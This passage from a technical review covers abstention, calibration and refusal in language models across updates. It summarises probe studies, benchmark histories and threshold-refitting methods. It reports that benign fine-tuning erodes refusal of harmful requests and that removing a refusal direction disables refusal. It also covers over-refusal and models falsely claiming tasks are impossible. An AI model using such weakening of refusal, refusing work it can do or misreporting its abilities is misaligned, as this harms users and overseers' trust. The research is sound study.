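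Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, compared probes with behaviour. They trained probes on eight chat models and applied them to 138 fine-tuned versions. Although the fine-tuning data were harmless, 84 of the versions complied with harmful requests at a rate at least 10 percentage points higher than the originals. The researchers read activations at the end of the request and again just before the answer, after the formatting text that separates the two. The table gives the median share of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests that remained after fine-tuning.

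| Position and probe | Versions that kept refusing | Versions that refused less |
|---|---|---|
| End of request, old probe | 101% | 103% |
| Just before answer, old probe | 87% | 38% |
| Just before answer, new probe | 95% | 67% |

The old probe's AUROC at the end of the request was at least 0.9987 in every version of the model, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the scores of harmful requests had moved closer to those of harmless ones, most of all for the requests the model went on to fulfil. The new probe recovered part of the lost separation, so some of the information had only changed form.

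Even just before the answer, the probe still ranked requests well, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. But in the versions that refused less, the old threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests there, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. If abstention works the same way, a developer who uses a probe to decide when to abstain should read it at the end of the question, because the same threshold would soon become unreliable just before the answer.

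These near-perfect figures are partly due to the choice of requests. On requests from other sources, the versions that refused less kept 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% just before the answer.

### Plots in which known and unknown merge

Shen and colleagues provide the main evidence that the knowledge boundary is lost. Their fine-tuned models almost completely stopped abstaining. To find the cause, they plotted the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in two dimensions. In the original model, ordinary facts formed one group, and questions about the invented facts in PISTOL and TOFU formed another. After full fine-tuning on PISTOL, both sets of questions overlapped with the ordinary facts. This was expected for PISTOL, which the model had now learned, but not for the TOFU questions, which it had never seen. LoRA had a similar effect.

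The plots and the probe results can both be right. The plots use principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which activations vary most, and these need not be the directions that separate known from unknown. Suppose the means of the two groups differ by 2 units along one direction, where each group has a standard deviation of 0.5. Along two other directions, the groups have the same mean and a standard deviation of 10. The plot will show the two wide directions, and the groups will overlap completely. A probe that reads the narrow direction will separate them with an AUROC of 0.998.

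Something similar happens in a real model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained a probe to distinguish questions that Qwen3-1.7B refused from those it answered wrongly. The probe's direction lay partly outside the plane of the two main components and was 63° from the line joining the two groups' averages. A classifier that used only those two components was still right 86.9% of the time, compared with 73.2% for always guessing "wrong answer".

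The same kind of plot separated the groups before fine-tuning, so the merging in Shen and colleagues' plots reflects a real change. But the plots don't show whether the information disappeared or moved out of the plotted plane. A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model would be a better test.

The position also matters. The plots show the final layer at the last position before the answer. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the signal was weaker just before the answer but intact at the end of the request. If abstention behaves similarly, the plots could show that the model fails to express the distinction as it begins its answer, even though the distinction survives elsewhere.

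Shen and colleagues also prove that abstention can't fall far unless the final activations for unknown questions move far. The proof assumes that the tendency to abstain varies smoothly with the model's raw output scores. But if training shifted the activations for every question by the same amount, in a direction that favours answering, the model would stop abstaining even though the activations for known and unknown questions stayed as far apart as before.

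Differences in the severity of training may explain some of the disagreement. Shen and colleagues' training was close to a worst case. The HotpotQA training had milder effects, and after it the model's refusal rate was still 23 points higher on false-premise questions than on answerable ones.

The amount of training can't be the whole explanation, since probes for harmful requests still worked after distillation on 800,000 examples. The content may matter more, because memorising invented facts teaches a model to treat unfamiliar names as familiar, which might damage the signal that abstention depends on. No experiment here separates these explanations. Separating them would require training one model on the same facts for different lengths of time and using both plots and probes at each stage.

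### Truthfulness, refusal and the analogy with safety

Some internal directions carry over much better than others. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with two assistants built from it: Meta's Instruct model and a version with only supervised fine-tuning. They computed a "truthfulness direction" by taking the average activation for true statements and subtracting the average for false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".

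A truthfulness probe from the pretrained model worked about as well on the assistants as their own probes did, losing at most 2.3 points of accuracy across six sets of statements. Adding the pretrained model's truthfulness direction to an assistant's activations also flipped its true-or-false judgements about as effectively as adding the assistant's own.

The equivalent direction for refusing harmful requests transferred poorly. The table shows how often the Instruct model refused when the researchers removed a refusal direction from its activations or added one.

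| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No change to activations | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model itself | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised version | 36% | 98% |
| Pretrained model | 95% | 8% |

This fits the idea that training changes how a model responds more than how it represents facts. But the pretrained model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so post-training mostly built a refusal mechanism rather than damaging an existing one. Judging whether a statement is true also differs from recognising that one doesn't know an answer.

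Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, examined how far the two kinds of refusal share a mechanism. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched requests: one about something fictional or unverifiable, one unsafe, and an acceptable version of each. For each kind of refusal, they computed the average change in activations from the acceptable request to the refused one.

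In six models, the two changes pointed in similar directions, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79. Unrelated directions in so many dimensions usually have a similarity near zero. Probes trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but accuracy was only 58–63% in the reverse case, where guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of refusal diverged most sharply in the final layers.

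The analogy is therefore strongest for the act of refusing, which fine-tuning weakened in Cao and colleagues' models. It is weaker for the recognition of harm, which survived. Detecting a dangerous request is a different task from detecting a gap in one's knowledge, so a model could have a robust signal for the first without having one for the second.

The abstention training in *AbstentionOPSD* changed the weights in a direction almost unrelated to the one that would strengthen safety refusals (initial cosine −0.03). Abstention and safety refusal can share a direction in activations and still respond to different changes in the weights.

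### Signals for a boundary that moves

A more basic limit of the abstention probes described so far is that they detect unanswerable questions, which stay unanswerable when the model changes. A probe can therefore identify these questions perfectly before and after training, even if the model has learned thousands of facts and forgotten thousands of others.

To test whether a probe still works when the boundary moves, researchers would train it to predict whether the old model answers correctly, apply it to the new model, and compare its predictions with the new model's answers. The questions whose status has changed matter most, because a probe can be wrong on all of them and still have fairly high overall accuracy. In the earlier made-up example, the model learned 150 answers and forgot 50, so a probe that still matched the old boundary would be right on 800 of the 1,000 questions but wrong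 on all 200 that had changed.

An old probe might fail this test even if the new model has a good internal signal. Du and colleagues copied activations between pretrained and post-trained models while the models judged whether statements were true. Activations from the pretrained models almost always worked in the post-trained ones, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training thus seems to add new ways of representing facts, which a probe trained earlier might miss.

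Probes that predict correctness are also sensitive to the choice of questions. *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested many kinds of probe on seven datasets. Although the model stayed the same, the probes separated correct from wrong answers much less well on datasets they had not been trained on, especially when the format also changed. A useful new probe needed only about 128–256 labelled answers, so developers could feasibly train one after each update and compare it with the old one.

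Some models may have little internal signal of this kind to preserve. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 questions, including 153 about obscure facts from before the end of its training data. The model got about two thirds of the obscure questions wrong but refused none of them. All 147 of its refusals concerned later events, and nearly all the questions about later events named a year. The model seems to respond to signs that a question is recent, not to its own uncertainty. If a developer taught it about those events, it might keep refusing the questions because they would still contain those signs.

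The activations of Qwen3-1.7B predicted whether its answers were correct better than the question's wording and category did, but by at most 3 points. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions. Whether a boundary can be "only unexpressed" after further training therefore depends partly on whether the model had a usable internal signal before that training.

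## Observations of released models across versions

Outsiders can't train probes on the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, whose weights are private, but they can ask each new version the same factual questions and count its errors and abstentions. In one series of such tests, the tendency to guess changed by up to 41 percentage points between versions, rising with some new versions and falling with others.

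*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs. It has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without tools, and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, "24.8" is correct and "25" is partially correct.

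The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of incorrect answers among all responses that were not fully correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

This is close to an under-refusal rate. The test also has a net score, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. Each wrong answer therefore subtracts 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. This penalty isn't in the prompt, so two models may guess at different rates because they act as if the penalties were different.

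### Why the rate misleads on its own

The rate leaves out how many questions a model gets right. Wrong answers as a share of all questions are

(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

If a model's accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, and the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of abstaining rises from 50% to 60%, wrong answers still fall from 30% of all questions to 24%, because fewer questions remain.

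A higher rate doesn't prove that a model has become more likely to guess. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 incorrectly, and abstains on 30. After further training, it correctly answers 20 of the questions on which it used to abstain, and its other responses stay the same. It now has 60 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. It has made no new errors, but its rate has risen from 50% (30 of 60 responses that weren't correct) to 75% (30 of 40).

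This affects Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 79% of the questions correctly and 12% incorrectly, leaving 9% for abstentions and partial answers. If it learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined, the higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to its index score. But its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which would subtract 0.14 points, so its score would fall by 0.04 points overall.

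A model with little knowledge can also have a low rate. The very small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the original test, at 1%.

### Version histories on the original test

The table shows results on the original 6,000 questions. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before answering. Some figures are calculated from others, such as a model's share of wrong answers, which is its accuracy minus its net score.

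| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | High | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Max | 59% | 92% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Max | About 54% | 60% | About 27% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Max | About 62% | 54% | About 20% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | 63% | 51% | 19% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Not stated | 36% | About 49% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Max | 67% | About 73% | 24% |
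| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | High | 56% | 88% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Not stated | 55% | About 50% | About 23% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 50% | 15% | 8% |

GPT models became more accurate from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, but they also guessed on a larger share of the questions they couldn't answer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this share was 41 points lower for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy was 4 points higher. A model can therefore abstain more without losing accuracy if it also learns more.

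The cheaper Sol line made a similar change over two releases. GPT-6 Sol's share of wrong answers was about 10 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its share of correct answers was also about 5 points lower. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol was 8 points more accurate than GPT-6 Sol and its rate was 6 points lower.

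Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, the rate rose from about 49% to 73%, while wrong answers fell from 31% of all questions to 24%. The Fable figures come from the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. Opus and Fable are different product lines, so the comparison covers more than an update to one model.

Gemini's rate moved the other way, falling by 38 points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro while accuracy barely changed, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. It fell by about another 35 points with Gemini 4 Argon, but accuracy also fell, by 5 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Argon's share of wrong answers was about 15 points lower than its predecessor's, so the change is a net improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about a third of the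 credit for a correct one.

Argon may have lost the 5 points because it had forgotten some answers or because it declined questions it could have answered. The test can't distinguish between these because it doesn't make models answer the questions they decline.

New facts probably explain little of the gain in accuracy across these versions. Jackson and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of the original questions depend on information first published in 2025, so most of the answers were already public when GPT-5 came out.

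### The revised test and the latest models

On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began using a revised test of 3,000 questions, version 1.1, in its index. The firm removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns that scores on the old and new versions are not directly comparable.

At the same effort setting, Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the original test and 4% on the revised one, although its accuracy changed by only 2 points. GPT-6 Astra's rate went from 51% to 50%. Faulty questions may explain part of the difference, since a correct response counts as an error if the answer key is wrong. Such cases could make up a large share of the few errors recorded for a model that seldom guesses. The revised test also uses a different grading model from the one in the original paper.

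The next table therefore includes only results from version 1.1.

| Model | Effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Max | – | 50% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Max | – | 59% | 12–21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Max | About 65% | 50% | About 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Max | 79% | About 57% | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 48% | 4% | 2% |
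| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 58% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on a larger share of the questions it couldn't answer than GPT-6 Astra did, reversing part of the earlier improvement. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks its accuracy second to Claude Fable 5.2's, which puts GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy between about 65% and 79%. The table shows the corresponding range of wrong answers. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra gives more wrong answers than GPT-6 Astra depends on how much its accuracy improved. If GPT-6 Astra answered 60% of the questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would need to answer more than 66% correctly to give fewer wrong answers.

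The two Claude models differ in the same way as the earlier pair. Fable 5.2 has a higher rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers. Fable 5.2's net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is 67, far above Fable 5.1's 43 on the original test. Most models score lower on the revised test, so much of that improvement is probably real.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon has higher accuracy than Argon (58% vs. 48%) but also a higher hallucination rate (11% vs. 4%). As a share of all questions, correct answers rose by 10 percentage points and errors by about 2.5. Carbon therefore gained about four correct answers for each extra error, and it scores higher than Argon unless the penalty for an error is more than about four times the credit for a correct answer.

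This change may have occurred because Carbon learned answers that Argon lacked, or because Argon abstained on some questions it could have answered. In the second case, Argon's very low rate came partly from over-refusal.

Effort settings also complicate the comparison. At medium effort, Carbon's rate was 4%, about the same as Argon's at high effort. Changing the effort setting can therefore change how often the model guesses by as much as the change of version did, without further training.

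### Refusing what a model can do

In released models, over-refusal is harder to observe than guessing. In the experiments on refusal-aware tuning, a prompt that invited the untuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to reply "I don't know" cut its correct answers on TriviaQA by 12.9 points and its wrong answers by 12.4, compared with an ordinary prompt. About half of its refusals therefore replaced answers that would have been correct.

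That result concerns a single version. A test for a stale abstention policy would repeat both prompts on a later version and check whether the model still refuses questions it has since learned to answer. AA-Omniscience uses only the prompt that invites abstention.

A model may also wrongly report that it cannot do a task. To measure this, an evaluator needs cases where a model reports that a task is impossible but completes it when told to try. The firm's AA-Briefcase test, which gives models multi-week office projects, could provide the reports. It includes a tool for abandoning a task, which models are instructed to use only if the task is impossible, not merely difficult. An evaluator could rerun the abandoned tasks without that tool and count how many the same model completed. Comparing this count across versions would show whether models' reports of what they cannot do stayed accurate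 as their abilities changed.

Developers' system cards, the safety and performance reports that accompany new models, sometimes use similar terms for something other than abstention. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". This means that it rarely refused harmless requests by mistaking them for harmful ones, which isn't evidence that it recognises what it knows. Kalai and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5-mini with the older o4-mini is more relevant because it shows a change similar to the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

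### What version histories leave unexplained

The larger shifts are too big to be chance, since the net scores hardly varied when Jackson and colleagues ran the original test ten times on a sample of models. But the results don't show what caused the shifts, because developers rarely disclose everything they changed. A new version may have a different pretrained model, new training data and a new reward for abstaining, and the developer may also have distilled or quantized it. GPT-6 Astra's lower rate could come from a penalty for wrong answers, better recognition of its own uncertainty, or both.

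Model size alone is an unlikely explanation. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models had more knowledge but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and *AbstentionBench* found that scale made little difference to abstention.

Even a model's name may not identify which model produced an answer. The leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a "fallback", so the older model may have answered some questions. Researchers could separate the effects of different training stages if developers released a checkpoint after each one, as the Allen Institute for AI did for Tülu 3. They could then give every checkpoint the same questions, once with an invitation to abstain and once without.

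## Trials of refitting the threshold without changing the weights

A team can often fix an outdated threshold by running the updated model on a few hundred labelled questions and choosing a new cut-off. This changes which answers the system lets through, but not the answers the model produces. It works well if the team has correct answers for each kind of question the system handles. Methods that don't use correct answers are less reliable, and no new cut-off helps if the model's confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

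### Choosing a new cut-off

A refit takes five steps:

1. Set aside some labelled questions and never train on them.
2. Finish the update and freeze the new model.
3. Run the new model on the questions and compute its scores.
4. Choose a new cut-off from those scores.
5. Release the model and the cut-off together.

The order matters because any training after step 3 changes the scores again. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), a study of phishing filters, recommends the same order after every update, with freshly collected examples. A team can also reuse an old set of examples if it still resembles what users ask and played no part in choosing the model. A team that uses the same set to pick the best of ten versions and to choose the cut-off will get a cut-off that is too optimistic.

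For conformal prediction, the rule in step 4 is exact. With m labelled questions and an allowed miss rate of α, the cut-off is the k-th smallest score among the correct answers, where

k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 200 questions and a 10% miss rate, 201 × 0.9 = 180.9, which rounds up to 181, so the threshold is the 181st smallest score, as in the earlier example. A new question's score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in a ranking with the other 200. It therefore falls at or below the threshold with probability 181/201, or 90.05%. The 180th smallest score would give 89.6%, just short of the 90% target.

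Shihab and colleagues use this rule in a routine they call calibration replay. They keep 200 labelled questions for each task and, after every update, refit a separate cut-off for each task the model has seen. By their recovery theorem, each new cut-off gives at least 90% set coverage on its own task, however far the weights have moved. The proof is the ranking argument above, so it requires only that the new questions come from the same source as the 200 and that the model stays fixed after the refit.

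They compared calibration replay with other refits on Llama-3 8B, after a mixed sequence of legal, exam and news tasks.

| Method | Loss of set coverage |
|---|---|
| Old cut-off | 33.1 points |
| New cut-off from the latest task only | 12.8 points |
| Temperature scaling for each task | 11.4 points |
| One new cut-off for all tasks together | 5.6 points |
| New cut-off for each task, 200 questions (calibration replay) | 1.8 points |
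| New cut-off for each task, 1,000 fresh questions | 1.1 points |

Across all five models and seven task sequences, calibration replay cut the average loss from 20.6 points to about 1.5. Accuracy did not change.

The remaining loss is probably random variation around the target rather than a consistent shortfall, since the theorem guarantees at least 90% coverage on average. With 200 questions, coverage after a refit has a standard deviation of about 2 points across samples of questions. Using more questions reduces this variation. On Llama-3 8B, the loss was 4.8 points with 50 questions per task and 0.6 with 1,000.

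Shihab and colleagues also state that calibration replay needs less than 1% of the memory of ordinary experience replay, but this is inconsistent with their own set-up. Calibration replay stores 1,600 questions for eight tasks, which have 80,000 training examples in total. Experience replay with 1% of the data would store only 800 examples.

Refitting the threshold can restore coverage without making the model useful. If a model has completely forgotten a task and guesses among four options, its prediction sets must hold 3.6 options on average to include the right one 90% of the time. Refitting would achieve that coverage, but a system that answers only when one candidate remains would abstain on almost every question.

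### Why one cut-off for all tasks falls short

A pooled cut-off guarantees 90% coverage only on average across the mixture of tasks. If two tasks are equally common, 98% coverage on the easy one and 82% on the hard one meets the guarantee. Shihab and colleagues prove that coverage on a task can fall below the target by as much as the total variation distance between that task's questions and the mixture, so it can fall further on tasks that differ more from the others.

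Separate cut-offs require the system to identify which task a question belongs to. That is easy for software that only sorts support tickets, but much harder for a general chatbot.

Temperature scaling changes the scores instead of the cut-off. It divides every logit by a constant T before converting the logits to probabilities. In the earlier sharpening example, where confidence rose from 0.73 to 0.88, setting T to 2 restores 0.73. Engineers usually choose the T that maximizes the average log-probability of the correct answers in a labelled set.

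This suits a team that derives its threshold from the penalty for errors, because the threshold doesn't have to change. But T is a single number fitted to an average, so the fit doesn't guarantee that a particular threshold will cover exactly 90% of the correct answers. This helps explain the 11.4 points of lost coverage.

Some scores are too coarse for temperature scaling to have any effect. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, and the model gave only 11 different values. Temperature scaling changes these values but not their order, so the best cut-off is still between the same two. The filter flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails with or without temperature scaling, against a target of 1%. A conformal cut-off, fitted on 2,000 legitimate emails, reduced this to 0.8%, but the filter then caught 87.5% of malicious emails, down from 93.8%.

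GPT-4o lost more detection for the same protection against false alarms. Its conformal cut-off flagged 0.1% of legitimate emails, but the share of malicious emails it caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. When the researchers averaged three sampled scores per email, the number of distinct scores rose to 105 and the filter caught 73.2% of malicious emails. A team that uses a model's stated confidence to decide when to abstain could face the same problem if the model states only a few round numbers.

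### From answer sets to abstention

When set coverage is 90%, meaning that 90% of a system's candidate sets contain the right answer, more than 10% of the answers users see can still be wrong. Suppose a system forms candidate sets for 100 questions and answers only the 50 whose sets hold one candidate. If it gets 10 of those wrong and the other 50 sets all contain the right answer, coverage is 90%, but 20% of the answers users see are wrong.

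Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, set the threshold on the error rate among answered questions instead. They tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B as decision models, which give a probability to each option in a fixed list. A small classifier turns signals such as the highest probability and the margin over the next option into an estimated risk of error. The researchers then certify a threshold on that risk:

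1. Split the labelled data in half.
2. Use the first half to fit the classifier and to propose thresholds.
3. Test the proposals on the second half, starting with the strictest.
4. Pass a threshold if the upper 90% confidence limit on its error rate is below the target.
5. Stop at the first failure and keep the last threshold that passed. If none passed, abstain on everything.

The certificate holds only for questions like those in the labelled data. The researchers also tested the thresholds on nine sets of changed questions, such as banking requests with 77 possible purposes, using three training runs of each model, for a total of 27 tests per model. The table gives results for a target error rate of 10%.

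| Rule | 0.6B: answered | 0.6B: wrong among answered | 0.6B: tests over target | 4B: answered | 4B: wrong among answered | 4B: tests over target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets with one candidate | 53.6% | 24.5% | 14 | 73.8% | 12.1% | 9 |
| Highest probability, certified | 43.4% | 16.0% | 15 | 55.5% | 7.7% | 5 |
| Estimated risk, certified | 37.9% | 6.4% | 5 | 55.8% | 4.8% | 3 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 33.3% | 5.2% | 4 | 60.1% | 6.2% | 6 |

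The choice of score mattered more than the added components. The full system adds other signals and stricter thresholds for unfamiliar inputs, but it exceeded the target about as often as the simpler risk estimate did.

At a target of 5%, certification failed in five of the six runs, and the full system abstained on every question, even those like the questions in its labelled data. In four of those runs, no proposed threshold passed. In the fifth, the strictest proposal failed and ended the procedure, although later ones would have passed. The system never exceeded the 5% target on the changed questions, but only because it answered almost none of them.

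Saeed and colleagues also refitted thresholds after updating the models on new tasks. They used 160 labelled questions per task and a target of 10%. This trial used one training run of each model.

| Questions | 0.6B: accuracy on all | 0.6B: answered | 0.6B: wrong among answered | 4B: accuracy on all | 4B: answered | 4B: wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 76.5% | 64.5% | 11.6% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 4.7% |
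| User requests (CLINC150) | 89.0% | 44.5% | 4.5% | 96.3% | 67.0% | 3.5% |
| Banking requests | 56.0% | 0% | – | 68.0% | 0% | – |
| Financial news topics | 60.2% | 1.2% | 40.0% | 69.7% | 7.3% | 27.3% |

With one threshold for all tasks, both models abstained on every CLINC150 request, so separate thresholds recovered many good answers. The refit failed on financial news in both models, but they answered very few questions there. About 2 of the small model's 5 answers and 6 of the larger model's 22 were wrong. The small model's 11.6% error rate on the original tasks is close enough to 10% that the difference could be chance.

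A team can also limit the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, as Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026) do in *Pause and Reflect*. This is a weaker promise to users, because a system that answers 40% of questions and gets a fifth of those wrong would still meet a 10% target, having answered 8% of all questions wrongly.

### The cost in labels

Certification fails so often at low targets because a small sample can't prove that errors are rare. If a system answers n labelled questions without an error, the upper 90% limit on its error rate is the value u that solves

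(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.1.

If every answer is correct, u is 5.1% with 44 answers and 4.99% with 45. A team therefore needs at least 45 answered questions to certify an error rate below 5% with 90% confidence, and more if any answer is wrong.

| Errors observed | Answers needed for 10% | Answers needed for 5% | Answers needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| 1 | 38 | 77 | 388 |
| 2 | 52 | 105 | 531 |
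| 4 | 78 | 158 | 798 |

These counts include only the questions the system answers. If it answers 30% of questions, getting 45 answers takes about 150 labelled questions, or 300 if the team uses half its data to propose thresholds.

Planning for the minimum number of answers is also risky, because a system with a true error rate of 2% gets 45 answers in a row right only 40% of the time, so it would usually fail a test it should pass. With 158 answers and up to four errors allowed, it would pass 79% of the time. A team with ten tasks and a 5% target could easily need several thousand labelled questions, although it can reuse them after later updates as long as they still resemble real use.

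### Refitting without labels

Correct answers can be expensive, especially in fields such as medicine, where only experts can supply them. Several methods use the pretrained model instead, because it is often better calibrated than the assistant built from it. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes DACA, which chooses the temperature that brings the assistant's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's on unlabelled questions.

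DACA uses only the questions on which the pretrained model and the assistant choose the same answer. Suppose the pretrained model chose A and gave B a probability of 10%, but the assistant has since learned to choose B. The 10% predates that learning, so it is a poor guide to whether the assistant is right, and matching it would make the assistant far too cautious.

DACA reduced the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct across the 57 MMLU subjects from 23.7% to 8.6%. Temperature scaling with labels did worse, at 9.8%, possibly because each subject had few labelled questions.

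But the questions DACA leaves out matter most when the knowledge boundary has moved, because they include those where training replaced a wrong answer with a right one, or the reverse. They are also common. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that a typical assistant disagreed with its pretrained model on 28.9% of medical exam questions and 46.7% of maths questions. DACA applies its temperature to these questions without checking it on them. If the assistant is right on 80% of the questions where the models agree and 50% of the others, a temperature that suits the first group will probably leave the assistant overconfident on the second.

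SupportCal includes these questions again but gives them less weight. A question gets more weight if the pretrained model gave the assistant's answer nearly as much probability as its own first choice, and if other pretrained models did too. This lowered average ECE from 6.7% to 5.1% on the medical questions and from 7.8% to 5.7% on the maths questions.

*SupportCal* also corrects the theory behind DACA, according to which the best temperature for a question with k options is infinite whenever the pretrained model gives the assistant's answer a probability below 1/k. *SupportCal* shows that the best temperature is finite exactly when the average of the assistant's logits, weighted by the pretrained model's probabilities, exceeds their plain average. For example, a question might have four options with assistant logits of 4, 3.8, 0 and 0 and pretrained probabilities of 0.20, 0.70, 0.05 and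 0.05. The pretrained probability of the assistant's answer is below 0.25, but the best temperature is finite because the weighted average is 3.46 and the plain average is 1.95. Disagreement between the two models therefore does less harm in some cases than DACA assumes.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to free-text answers in *BaseCal*. They give the assistant's answer to the pretrained model and use the average probability it assigns to the answer's words as the confidence. The table shows ECE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

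| Questions | No correction | BaseCal | Temperature fitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.046 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.091 |

BaseCal nearly matched the labelled method on TriviaQA but was far behind on the other three sets. Its calibration errors there were 19 to 30 points, so a threshold of 0.75 would be a poor guide to the model's actual accuracy. However, fitting a temperature with labels on one set and using it on another raised ECE by 0.089 on average, because the model's accuracy differs between sets. A version of BaseCal that learns to imitate the pretrained model's activations transferred almost perfectly between sets.

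All these methods fail if the reference is badly calibrated. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method and suggests using a small labelled set to choose the reference when a team has no other reason to trust one.

A team can also use an earlier version of the model as the reference. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own answers to 3,000 questions for five rounds. They first calibrated the original model with labels. After each round, they chose the temperature at which the new model's average entropy matched that of the calibrated original. The table gives ECE after five rounds, except in the last row, which is for the 8B model trained on reference answers alone.

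| Training | Original temperature | Matched without labels | Refitted with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| Focal loss, which gives less weight to confident words | 0.147 | 0.094 | 0.091 |
| Reference answers only, 8B model | 0.247 | 0.057 | 0.059 |

Matching worked almost as well as using labels in all but one of the training variants. But it assumes that the new model should be as uncertain as the old one, and the 1.7B model's accuracy stayed between 55% and 58% in every variant. If training had raised accuracy from 57% to 75%, matching would have kept confidence near 57% and caused over-refusal. It would also have hidden the loss if the model had forgotten many answers. The method therefore suits updates that change a model's confidence but have little effect on its accuracy.

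Reweighting old data addresses a different problem, a change in the questions users ask. The team keeps its old labelled questions but gives more weight to those that resemble the new ones. It sets the weights with a classifier trained to tell old questions from new ones by the model's internal representations of them. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four models that detect harmful prompts, and it failed for three. For those three, the classifier separated old from new perfectly, so every old example looked unlike the new ones and received the same minimum weight, which has the same effect as not reweighting.

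On one type of change, compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised set coverage by 33 points for one model and 20.5 for another. But the old examples were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test mixed a change in the questions with a change in the correct labels. Even without this problem, a team would have to rescore the old questions after a model update before reweighting them.

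### What a new cut-off cannot fix

A cut-off can only use the order in which the scores place the answers. Gu and colleagues prove how much this limits abstention. Let p be the accuracy if the system answers everything, C the share of correct answers with confidence above the cut-off, and W the share of wrong answers above it. Accuracy among the answers given then exceeds p by

p(1 − p)(C − W) / [C − (1 − p)(C − W)].

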